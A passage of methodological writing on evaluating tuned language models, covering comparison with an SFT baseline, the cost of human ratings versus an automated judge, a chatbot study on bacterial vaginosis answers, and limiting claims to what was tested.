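Each comparison is with the SFT model, and the difference has to be larger than chance would explain. At ten minutes per reply, one specialist can rate the 130 replies for the second claim in about 22 hours. Without the judge, reaching the same precision would take 400 ratings, or about 67 hours.

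*A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* shows how to limit a claim to what was tested. Its researchers put the same 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis to five chatbots and had clinicians score the answers. They state that they didn't assess patients' understanding, behavior or clinical outcomes, so readers can use the results to compare the chatbots' answers but not to conclude that any chatbot improved a patient's health.

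Cost is a weaker objection when it comes from a retailer that plans to use the model on all its customers. The retailer already answers complaints and records the outcomes, so it mainly has to pay for random assignment and blind checks of the records. If it can't afford to check a few thousand complaints, it won't be able to tell whether the model is handling the next 500,000 badly.

A narrower claim may look less impressive in a title, but it can still be interesting. Wang and Ge could have reported that three people who had stayed in hotels strongly preferred how the tuned model replied to negative reviews. That would have given other researchers a reason to try the method with guests who had complained.
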